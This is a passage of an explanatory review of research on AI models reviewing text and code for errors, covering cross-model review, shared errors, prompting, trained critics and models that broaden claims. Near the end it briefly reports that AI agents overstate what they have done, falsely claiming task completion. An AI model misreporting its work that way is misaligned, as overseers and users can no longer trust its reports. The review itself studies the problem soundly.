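Song looked for the same pattern elsewhere, with mixed results. The reviewers checked a model's analyses of 12 news articles against 43 errors identified from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. GPT-5.4 again had the highest F1, 24.4% compared with 20.7% for a fresh session of Claude, but every reviewer's precision was below 16%. On ReaLMistake, an older collection of model answers with real errors, a mixed pair found about as many faulty answers as two reviews by the model that had written them (a difference of 0.5 points, well within chance). The reviewers in that test judged only whether an answer contained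 an error, and they date from early 2024, so the result is weak evidence either way.

Varying the instructions can also produce different findings. In a security audit of two software libraries, Song asked three models to review the code as an attacker, a defender and an architect. Findings overlapped by an average of 22.8% when the same model took different roles, and 15.2% when different models took the same role. Nobody checked which findings were real, so different false alarms might partly explain the lower overlap between models.

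### Ability or difference

GPT-5.4 differs from Claude Opus 4.6 in its developer and training, and it may also be the better reviewer of these texts. Song's design can't separate these explanations, because it has one generator and only one model at each level of ability. A clearer test would have each model review both its own work and the other's.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, did this with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, could not run the code, and wrote the final program itself. The share of programs that passed all the hidden tests was:

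| Generator | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Review by a different model does not always improve the work. Claude's review improved GPT-5.5's work, but GPT-5.5's review made Claude's worse. On GPT-5.5's drafts, Claude's review saved only six more programs than GPT-5.5's review of its own work. Claude also solved slightly more problems by writing the programs alone than by reviewing GPT-5.5's.

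Some of the harm comes from letting the reviewer rewrite the draft. GPT-5.5 repaired 3 of Claude's failing programs and broke 13 that worked, in one case by replacing a sound method with a faulty one. Xiang and colleagues point out that Claude's drafts left little to repair, so the results don't separate the effect of the reviewer's ability from that of the draft's quality.

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, kept the generator fixed and changed the reviewer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of 100 olympiad maths problems. Each reviewer then accepted or rejected the solutions, without seeing the right answers:

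- The same model, in a separate call, rejected 41 of the 48 wrong answers and 18 of the 52 right ones, a recall of 85% and a precision of 69%.
- gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, rejected 27 of the wrong answers and only 1 right one, a recall of 56% and a precision of 96%.
- Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems, rejected 2 answers in total, both of them wrong.

After a rejection, the generator could revise once. Final accuracy rose to 64% with gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer and to 58% when the generator reviewed its own work. Only the first gain was significant, and the difference between the two results was not.

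The generator wrongly rejected 18 right answers but changed only 3 of them, all to wrong answers. A person who trusted every finding would have lost far more right answers.

Tanveer attributes gpt-oss-20b's precision to its ability, and Llama's results do suggest that a reviewer needs some minimum ability. But gpt-oss-20b also came from a different model family, so its precision could be due to either. 16% of its reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances, which lowered both its recall and its number of false rejections. Tanveer also had to shorten the reviewers' input, cutting long solutions to their last 2,000 characters. This changed Llama's reviews from mostly empty replies to fluent prose that still accepted nearly everything.

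These experiments make it hard to recommend a different model as the reviewer just because it is different. A weak outside reviewer can add nothing or make the results worse, and where a strong one helped, nobody has shown how much of the improvement came from using a different model.

### Documents, code and outdated knowledge

The best sign in Song's data that using a different model helps in itself comes from the ten technical tutorials. All six cross-model setups scored higher on them (F1 from 30.1% to 42.1%) than all four Claude setups (17.4% to 24.5%). Ability alone does not easily explain this, because even Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest outside reviewer overall, scored higher than every Claude setup.

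On the ten programs, the order was reversed. Claude in a fresh session scored 40.7%, GPT-5.4 scored 37.2% with the request and 29.8% without it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 23.4% without it. Song conjectures that the model that wrote the code reviews it better because it shares an understanding of the code's structure, whereas a tutorial benefits from a reader with different expectations about its contents.

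Claude's lead over GPT-5.4 on code came entirely from precision (46.9% against 35.6%), while GPT-5.4 had higher recall (40.0% against 36.7%). The scoring treats a real defect that nobody planted as a false alarm, so a reviewer would lose precision for noticing genuine bugs in Claude's original code. Song did not check how often this happened or test either ranking for significance, so it would be premature to have the generating model review code and a different model review documents.

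Outside reviewers also raise false alarms when their own knowledge is incomplete. If the text mentions a tool released after a reviewer's training ended, the reviewer may report that the tool does not exist. Song sorted the outside reviewers' 1,995 false alarms by keyword and attributed 187 of them (9.4%) to the reviewer's own knowledge. In 136 of those, the reviewer had flagged a feature or tool as non-existent. Nobody validated the sorting, and some of the tools may have been missing from the reviewer's training for reasons other than their release date.

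*RealFactBench* (2025), a fact-checking benchmark, provides more direct evidence about dates. Models did significantly worse on claims from 2025 on than on claims from before 2024. The recent claims may also have been harder in other ways, but in one example a model with web search found current evidence and correctly refuted a claim. A reviewer with web search can check an unfamiliar name before reporting it as an error.

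The severity a reviewer assigns to a finding helps little in spotting these false alarms. The outside reviewers in Song's experiment rated 70.0% of their correct findings and 54.7% of their false alarms as major or critical.

### Errors that models share

Even a capable model from another developer may have learned the same false belief as the generator. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second set of questions, mostly with ten options each, 349 models had an average agreement of 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

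Models from the same developer agreed more, but models from different developers could also agree closely. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though they have no publicly known connection. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their developers and designs differed. So as models improve, there may be fewer errors for a second model to catch, but it may share more of those that remain.

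The researchers also had some models mark other models' answers. A marker tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. A reviewer makes the same mistake when it approves a false statement that it would have made itself. The problem is probably less severe in report review than in marking multiple-choice answers, because a reviewer can find a contradiction or a missing step in a report without having the right answer.

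Song's pairs show some of this dependence. If Claude's and GPT-5.4's reviews had been independent, the expected share of errors found by at least one of them would be

r₁ + r₂ − r₁r₂ = 0.373 + 0.427 − 0.159 ≈ 0.641,

where r₁ and r₂ are their separate recalls. That is 96 errors, and the pair found 85. Shared false beliefs are one possible cause. Another is that some planted errors were simply easy for any reviewer and others hard.

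Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, examined a task closer to checking claims against evidence. Nine models from seven families judged whether one short text supports another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that the panel was worth is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / 4.13 ≈ 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was right only 90.9% of the time.

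On a second set of items, the panel's majority vote was right 77.7% of the time, while its best single member, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 84.2% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. The result is still evidence against treating agreement among several models as strong confirmation.

Using a different kind of automated judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models that grade work against a list of criteria. The two kinds made correlated errors, even when they came from different vendors and when the researchers used more capable versions. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct grades.

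Human reviewers differ from each other far more than AI models do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists assess criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Reviews by two different AI models overlapped by 21.0%, and reviews by two people by 3.1%, so a second model is more likely than a second person to repeat what the first reviewer reported. The overlap between models is not a measure of shared error, because some of it must consist of real faults that any good reviewer should report. The models also added to the human reviews, since about a quarter of their criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned.

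## Instructing and training a reviewer to find faults

A user can ask any reviewer model to look for problems in general, to check for a list of defined error types, or to search for one type of error. Developers can also train a model specifically to find faults.

### A general request, a list or one target

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared the three levels of instruction on short passages that argued step by step that the behaviour in a picture was morally acceptable or unacceptable. Some passages were sound. In the others, the researchers had removed a step that the conclusion needed, or added a contradiction or an invented detail.

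The general prompt asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The list prompt defined the three error types and asked which, if any, was present. The targeted prompt also told the model to check whether a necessary premise was missing.

| Prompt | Sound passages wrongly flagged | Omissions found | Contradictions found | Invented details found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
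| List | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Targeted at omissions | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Replacing the general prompt with the list improved detection of all three types without increasing false alarms. Detection of omissions improved most, probably because they leave nothing on the page and a reviewer without a definition does not look for them.

On 100 sound passages, the targeted prompt would raise 50 false alarms, compared with 20 for the list prompt. If the user also had 10 passages with an omission, the list prompt would find about 8 of them, and about 28% of its flags would be correct. The targeted prompt would find 9, and about 15% of its flags would be correct. The user would have to check 30 more false alarms to find roughly one more omission. If 100 passages had omissions instead of 10, checking the same 30 extra false alarms would let the user find 11 more omissions, which might be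 worth the effort.

The model also found fewer contradictions and invented details with the targeted prompt than with the list. Park and colleagues suggest that it over-applied the category it had been prompted to look for. It is therefore safer to add a search for one type of error to a general review than to replace the general review with it.

The list prompt defined exactly the errors the researchers had planted, an advantage it would not have in ordinary use. Park and colleagues point out that the errors that most need detecting may be ones nobody thought to list.

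Detailed instructions also helped on whole scientific papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. The errors were in citations, mathematics, numbers and general matters such as consistency. Three models reviewed the papers with either a one-sentence request for a referee report or a 978-line prompt. Their recall was:

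| Reviewer | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, 978 lines | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, 978 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

The long prompt helped the weaker reviewers most, but it did not make up for using a weaker model. On astrophysics, GPT-5.5 with a one-sentence prompt found more errors than either of the other models did with the 978-line prompt. The long prompt's benefit doesn't seem to come from its length. With a concise version of the instructions, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning, which was better than with the long version in one field and worse in the other. Both versions covered the four kinds of error that the researchers had planted, an advantage that Park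 and colleagues' list also had.

The long prompt had mixed effects on false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues measured what share of the findings on clean copies of the papers were clearly false. On the machine-learning papers, the long prompt raised this share for all three models, to between 11.5% and 22.7%. On the astrophysics papers, it raised Claude's share from 1.0% to 5.2% and lowered GPT-5.5's from 8.7% to 3.4%. The share can be misleading because it can rise while the number of false findings falls. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 made 9 false findings with the long prompt instead of 12, but its total findings fell from 131 to 69.

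Instructions can't make a weak reviewer reliable. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models found 12.1% of 145 known manuscript errors, and still only 22.2% when the prompt emphasised verification.

Telling a reviewer how many errors to find is risky. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages with three to seven grammar errors each, and stated an error count that was two too high or two too low. This difference of four shifted the average reported count by 3.3 to 3.7 for the GPT and Claude models, but by only about 0.2 for the two Gemini models.

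One passage in Yang's test had four errors. When the prompt gave no number, GPT-4o reported one of them. When the prompt said there were six, it reported the same error and invented five more, including four spaces that were not in the text. Saying only that the text contained errors had a much smaller effect, adding less than one finding on average. Asking for "the five biggest problems" in a report probably carries a similar risk of invented findings, though Yang tested only grammar.

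### Narrow checkers side by side

Instead of giving one reviewer a long list, a developer can build a separate checker for each type of error. Gooen (2025), in *Announcing RoastMyPost*, describes a tool of this kind for blog posts and research documents, released in December 2025. Its checkers work quite differently from each other:

- Fact Check looks up claims with the search service Perplexity and then judges them.
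- Fallacy Check gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a list of possible reasoning errors and filters the results at the end. It does not search the internet.
- Forecast Check turns the author's predictions into explicit questions and compares the author's probabilities with those of a forecasting tool.
- Math Check tries to calculate the answer with a program and falls back on a language model if that fails.
- Link Check tests whether each linked page exists, but not whether the page is relevant.
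- Spell Check identifies British or American spelling with a simple script, then uses a language model to find mistakes.

There is also a general evaluator that reads the whole post and makes up to five comments.

Most of the checkers split the post into chunks and examine each one separately, in parallel where possible. Their findings are only lightly merged. They appear as comments beside the text, grouped by checker, and the reader can switch each group on or off. One early user found the display overwhelming because it showed so many findings at once and some overlapped.

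Splitting a post makes the review fast, but it removes context that a checker may need. Gooen describes the Fallacy Check as overly critical and warns that the Fact Check often makes mistakes because it lacks context. One author complained that the tool marked a post's main thesis as false and cited as proof the arguments the post was written to rebut. Another user, in the comments on *Announcing RoastMyPost*, reported that the tool wrongly assumed the author believed a company in a quoted fictional scenario was real. It also claimed that GPT-5 and Grok 4 did not exist. That error came from the Fallacy Check, which cannot look anything up, and is the same kind of false alarm that outdated knowledge caused in Song's experiment.

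Users found the tool handy for spotting confusing phrases, but one who clicked through many of its flags saw almost none that called for an edit. These anecdotes can't establish how often the tool is wrong. Gooen recommends using it to flag possible problems to a person, but considers it too unreliable for public verdicts on a text.

Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, is a more elaborate set of checkers for scientific papers. One checks mathematics with computer algebra, another recalculates numbers with code, and a third retrieves the cited papers and compares them with the claims. For general issues, two models from different developers write separate reports and a model from a third developer merges them.

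Skepthical found 70.6% of the planted errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning. Its false-alarm shares were only 2.8% and 4.0%. But GPT-5.5 with the concise prompt came within 2 percentage points of Skepthical's recall in both fields, and neither difference was significant. Splitting the work therefore gave little overall advantage in recall over a strong model with good instructions.

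The advantage was clearest on citations in astrophysics, where Skepthical found 46.7% of the errors and no other system found more than 26.7%. Skepthical was required to retrieve the cited papers, while Claude Code, a coding agent that worked from the same instructions, had access to them but never retrieved one. A separate checker seems most useful when it requires a step that a general reviewer would skip.

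### People working with trained critics

A critic is a reviewer model trained to find faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained critics on comments that people had written about summaries. They then asked people to list as many flaws as they could in a summary. Some worked alone, and others also saw eight comments from a critic, which they could use, edit or ignore.

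The assisted readers found about 50% more flaws. To check that they weren't simply accepting bad suggestions, the researchers included summaries in which the writers had deliberately hidden a flaw. The share of reviews that caught the hidden flaw rose from 27% without assistance to 45% with it. The writers also judged the readers' comments, and considered 71% valid with assistance and 73% without. The critic therefore helped readers find more flaws without noticeably lowering the quality of their comments.

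OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that models were better at telling that a summary was flawed than at explaining what was wrong with it, and that larger models did not close the gap. A reviewer may therefore recognise a bad text without producing a usable finding. The paper also acknowledges that summaries are an easy case, since people need only about ten minutes to evaluate one.

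OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, reviewed computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, created most of its training data by paying programmers to sabotage programs that ChatGPT had written:

1. A programmer inserted a subtle bug and described it as if reporting it in a code review.
2. The programmer checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not enforce this strictly.
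3. The programmer rated several critiques of the altered program, knowing where the bug was.
4. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these ratings, then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

The known bug gave the raters something definite to look for, and they agreed with each other more when they had a description of a bug. Critics trained without the sabotaged programs did much worse.

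Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more invented problems and trivial complaints. To control this trade-off, the researchers had CriticGPT generate 28 candidate critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

r + λh,

where r is the reward model's score, h is the number of passages the critique comments on, and λ is a setting the researchers choose. A higher λ favours longer critiques. The four settings they tried gave an average of two to five comments. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting was best, because that depends on how much harm a missed bug or a false alarm does in the work that follows.

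The researchers also compared critics alone, people alone, and people who started from CriticGPT's comments. The people had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Working alone, they wrote much less comprehensive critiques than CriticGPT but invented far fewer problems. With CriticGPT's help, they wrote critiques about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's, with fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than CriticGPT but more than people alone. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so they probably helped mainly by removing false alarms.

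CriticGPT was also useful outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT answers that a person had rated flawless, most of which contained no code. In 24% of the cases where it reported a problem, a second person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers by a similar amount. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem.

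### Rubber-stamping and reference solutions

Critics can also fail by approving everything, which Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) call "rubber-stamping" in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*. When they asked the model Qwen2.5-72B to check mathematical solutions, it often endorsed wrong steps and gave a plausible explanation of why they were right. Sometimes it approved every step and then rejected the final answer.

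To fix this, the researchers showed the model a correct solution to the same problem before it judged the doubtful one. The model first worked out the key ideas of the correct solution, then checked the other solution step by step, stopped at the first error and wrote a correction. The researchers kept a critique only if the model, in a separate check, judged the corrected solution right. About half of the critiques passed, including 92% of those on a set of school problems but only 27% of those on olympiad problems.

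Tang and colleagues then trained the model on these critiques without showing it the reference solutions, so the critic can work without one. They measured how often the critic reached the right answer after reviewing a solution. Training raised this rate from 39.7% to 50.0% on deliberately wrong solutions, but only from 61.7% to 62.9% on the model's own solutions. Many of the model's own solutions were already correct, which left less room for improvement, but the result is still discouraging for self-review.

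The researchers also tried having a model insert errors into correct solutions, much as OpenAI's programmers had done with code. A critic trained on these errors had an average accuracy of 49.0%, compared with 53.0% with no training. The model's errors were repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips and mixed-up variables. People may plant better errors, though the two studies also differed in subject and training method. The result is also a reason to be cautious about tests like Song's, in which a model planted the errors.

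How developers reward a critic affects its balance between missed errors and false alarms. *Critique-RL* (2025) describes critics for school maths that were rewarded only according to how another model revised its answer. Some of the rewards made the critics too cautious, so they encouraged the other model to keep wrong answers. Others made them too aggressive, so they led the model to change right ones. None of the rewards taught the critics to distinguish right answers from wrong ones well.

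### From code and mathematics to prose

Code and mathematics are convenient for training reviewers because someone can usually check whether a finding is right, by running a test or comparing an answer with the known one. A report on housing policy has no reference solution, though its sources and data might serve part of the same purpose. *ReCrit* (2026) trains critics on science questions with definite answers and lists this as its main limitation, because open-ended tasks would need stronger judges.

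Some models critique prose, mainly scientific papers. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) describes Remor, a 2025 system whose training rewards criticism, relevance and practical suggestions, because many AI reviews are shallow. But training on reviews doesn't guarantee that a model can find errors. Zubeldia and colleagues tested OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 reviews of machine-learning papers. It found 1.1% of the planted errors in astrophysics and 1.7% in machine learning, the field it was trained on. It may have learned to imitate reviews without learning to check a paper for errors.

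Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *PaperCritic* by rewarding individual findings. They collected about 23,000 criticisms of 989 machine-learning papers, written by human reviewers and by a language model. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each criticism rested on correct premises and raised a serious doubt about one of the paper's main claims. Only 27% met both conditions. The researchers trained a small model (4 billion parameters) on these good criticisms, then rewarded it for the F1 of its own reviews. Precision was the share of its findings that met both conditions, so a genuine fault that no earlier reviewer had noticed could still count as correct. Recall was the share of the known good criticisms that it covered.

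| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCritic | 47.4% | 51.4% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0% | 55.2% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 73.8% | 39.1% |
| PaperCritic without the reward for recall | 65.0% | 10.3% | 13.2% |
| PaperCritic without the check on premises | 13.1% | 53.0% | 17.6% |

PaperCritic had the highest F1 because fewer of its findings were bad. Claude Opus 5 covered far more of the known criticisms, so it might suit someone who wants to miss as little as possible and has time to discard false alarms. The last two rows show how strongly the reward affects a critic, which makes few criticisms when recall isn't rewarded and many unfounded ones when premises aren't checked.

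GPT-5.4 both labelled the training data and scored these reviews, so PaperCritic may have learned to write reviews that GPT-5.4 in particular scores highly. But when Gemini 3.8 Flash scored them instead, PaperCritic's lead over the other two models grew to about 11 points. There is much less evidence from human judges. Seven experts each compared PaperCritic's review of one paper with DeepSeek's, and five preferred PaperCritic's.

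Training on machine-learning papers also improved results on papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, where F1 rose from 22.7% for the untrained model to 58.7%. The gains were smaller on legal contracts (13.8% to 20.1%) and code (7.2% to 10.5%). On feedback about stories, the model found 90% of known problems, up from 78%, but the test did not measure false alarms.

Skill at finding faults therefore seems to transfer partly between subjects, as CriticGPT's results on answers without code also suggest. But a critic's recall and precision in one subject are a poor guide to how well it will do in another. PaperCritic's F1 on code was still only 10.5% after training, so a developer who wants a critic for policy reports would have to test it on policy reports.

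## Finding claims stronger than their evidence

Nobody can tell from a sentence alone whether it claims too much, so a reviewer has to read it next to its evidence. The check has four steps:

1. Extract the claim word for word, because a paraphrase may already be stronger or weaker than the original.
2. Find its evidence, including any results that count against it.
3. Compare the two in strength (whether something may happen, does happen or always happens), range (which cases the claim covers) and kind (whether it reports an association or a cause).
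4. Propose wording that the evidence supports.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) similarly divides a claim into a hypothesis, its strength, its boundary and its modal status. Li gives four remedies for a claim that exceeds its evidence: collect more evidence, weaken the claim, narrow its boundary, or change its status, for example by presenting it as a hypothesis. Li also recommends pairing each claim with a stronger one that the evidence does not support, so that readers know where the evidence stops. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test whether writers who do this overclaim less.

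The invented memo passage began with "Our reviewer finds errors reliably". This claim is too strong and too wide for the evidence, which is that the reviewer found 18 of 24 planted errors in one company's memos. The small sample further weakens the support for "reliably". If the 24 errors are treated as independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 55% to 88%. The present tense "finds" also makes the claim wider, because it extends the result of one past test to future use. The sentence makes no causal claim, so it is not the wrong kind of claim. It would be if it said that the reviewer had reduced errors in the company's reports, when the company knew only that errors had fallen since it started using the reviewer. More experienced staff could also have caused the fall.

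A reviewer could propose, "In a test on 20 memos from one company, our reviewer found 18 of 24 planted errors. We did not test it on other texts or on errors that nobody had planted." Merely adding a hedge, as in "Our reviewer may find errors reliably," would be a poor repair because it weakens the claim without telling readers what the test covered.

### How often models broaden a claim

Language models often make claims broader when they summarise. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three kinds of broad conclusion:

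- Generic statements, which describe a whole category without saying how many or which members. One trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide improved blood-sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients, without the dose or the period.
- Present-tense results. "Did not result in" more irregular heartbeats, in a study of coffee drinkers, became "does not significantly increase" them.
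- Recommendations. One study described its results as supporting a Mediterranean diet for heart patients, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that doctors should consider it as a preferred diet.

The comparison with human writers covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. It used the 100 medical articles, which experts had already summarised for the journal service NEJM Journal Watch. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The difference in frequency was smaller than this odds ratio. If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, for instance, about 76% of the models' summaries would have, which is less than twice as many. The human writers were also specialists writing for other specialists, and university press offices might have done worse than they did.

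Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. With a simple request for a summary, the count rose to 89 for Llama 3.3 70B, 65 for ChatGPT-4o, 46 for DeepSeek and 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's count was 40, twice that of the abstracts (p = 0.064). The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that its summaries are faithful.

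When the prompt told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion were 1.9 times as high as with the simple request. DeepSeek's count of broad conclusions rose from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. The reason is unknown. The instruction may be too vague, because a model can drop a qualifier such as "over 26 weeks" without writing anything that looks inaccurate.

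Peters and Chin-Yee judged summaries against the original wording and did not assess whether the original claims were warranted. Some of the broader statements may therefore have had enough evidence, and some faithful summaries may have repeated an exaggeration. Broadening a claim is also more harmful in some uses than in others. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that a person deciding whether to read a paper may need only the direction of its result, whereas someone writing a clinical guideline needs the conditions under which it holds. They warn that a summary made for the first purpose may be used for the second, but present this as a prediction because nobody has tracked a summary from one use to another.

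### Newer models

The newest models in that experiment date from early 2025. Two studies from 2026 cover later models, though neither repeats the experiment.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked models to rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and measured whether the new sentence expressed more or less certainty. In one task the model rewrote a scientific finding as if for *The New York Times*. The largest model tested from each of three developers changed the level of certainty in roughly half of the sentences or more:

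| Model | Certainty raised | Certainty lowered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% |

Most models in the study raised certainty more often than they lowered it, but in this task GPT-5.4 more often lowered it. A reviewer that looks only for exaggeration would miss most of GPT-5.4's distortions. Journalists' articles on the same findings changed the certainty in 23.9% of cases, but this is not a controlled comparison because the journalists had other aims and more context.

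These percentages are approximate. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged which of two sentences was more certain, and people agree only weakly on such judgments (0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The judge matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual did.

Instructions helped more in this study than in the earlier one. On the news task, adding three instructions, the last of which was to preserve the original certainty, reduced the share of changed sentences from 64.3% to 41.9%, averaged over five models. The instructions also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, so they mostly corrected the average but left many individual errors. The two studies disagree about temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at a temperature of zero, while Belem and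 colleagues found more distortion, so lowering the temperature is not a dependable remedy.

Repeated rewriting can make overstated claims more common. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, it had raised the certainty in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. On scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. A reviewer should therefore compare a much-edited text with the evidence, not just with the previous draft, because each draft may differ only slightly from the one before.

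Research reports that draw on many sources are harder to check, because the evidence may point in several directions. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) uses "smoothing" for a conclusion that has some support but is stronger or broader than the cited sources together warrant. The pipeline extracts a report's main conclusions, and two agents then go through all the documents the report cites. A support agent collects evidence for each conclusion, and a skeptic agent collects evidence that limits or contradicts it. The pipeline groups the evidence by topic, and a judge scores each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more counts as material smoothing, and 4 or more as severe.

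In one example, a report concluded that one method of generating images appeared more promising than another. It cited a paper reporting that its system, built on the favoured method, beat a rival in human evaluations. But in the paper's results table, the system scored lower than the rival on an automated test. A reviewer that stopped at the first supporting passage would have approved the conclusion.

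The ranges below cover four sets of research questions:

| System | Conclusions materially smoothed | Severely smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8–27.4% | 1.2–2.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22.7–31.6% | 1.9–4.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.7–54.0% | 2.7–8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.1–59.5% | 5.4–9.1% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 58.8–68.5% | 7.1–13.1% |
| QUEST (open) | 55.2–73.0% | 11.6–23.0% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85.0–93.4% | 22.5–35.4% |

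The absolute figures depend on how strict the judge is, and an agent told to look for limitations will usually find some. The differences between systems are more informative, since the same procedure produced all the figures. Gemini's reports were the longest and cited two to five times as many documents as those from the two GPT systems, so the skeptic had more material to examine. That may not explain Gemini's scores, though, because within each system the number of cited documents was almost unrelated to smoothing.

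*Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that language models rated generic scientific conclusions higher than either laypeople or experts did, so models may write broad statements partly because they rate them as more credible. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect another possible cause, that human raters reward confident answers during training. Belem and colleagues tested a third, that models strengthen claims they already treat as true, and found no meaningful correlation.

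AI agents also overstate what they have done. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic's reports on its Claude 5 models score false claims of having completed a task, and OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. A reviewer can apply the same check to these claims, using the record of the agent's actions as the evidence.

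### Scoring overstatement in research papers

RIGOURATE, the study of exaggeration in machine-learning papers, scores claims against their evidence on a scale from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). James and colleagues took 872 papers submitted to two large conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, using only papers that had received the same overall score from every peer reviewer. Eight language models identified the authors' own claims in the abstracts and introductions, 10,641 in total. The models then selected supporting evidence from the body of each paper and scored each claim against it.

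Each model scored a claim first with only the paper's evidence, then once with each peer review added. The reviews were meant to draw attention to weaknesses that a model might overlook, such as missing experiments. They had a small effect, raising 51.0% of the scores, lowering 32.6%, and increasing the average by 0.028. For the test claims, the final label is the average of all these scores across the models, so it mainly reflects the models' scoring.

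To check the labels, two PhD-level raters each scored 30 claims on a five-point scale. Agreement between the automatic scores and the human ratings was 0.62, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. James and colleagues call this agreement substantial, but the check covered well under 1% of the claims.

They then tested how well other models reproduced the labels for 1,063 claims from 77 papers. Their main measure was the concordance correlation coefficient,

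CCC = 2ρσ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²),

where ρ is the correlation between the model's scores and the labels, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets, and μ₁ and μ₂ are their means. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. A model that ranked every claim correctly but scored each one 0.3 too high would have a perfect ordinary correlation, and the last term would lower its CCC.

| Model | CCC | Average error |
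|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, high reasoning setting | 0.493 | 0.204 |
| Ovis2-34B | 0.493 | 0.154 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no extra training | 0.323 | 0.237 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on text | 0.529 | 0.156 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on text and images | 0.578 | 0.153 |

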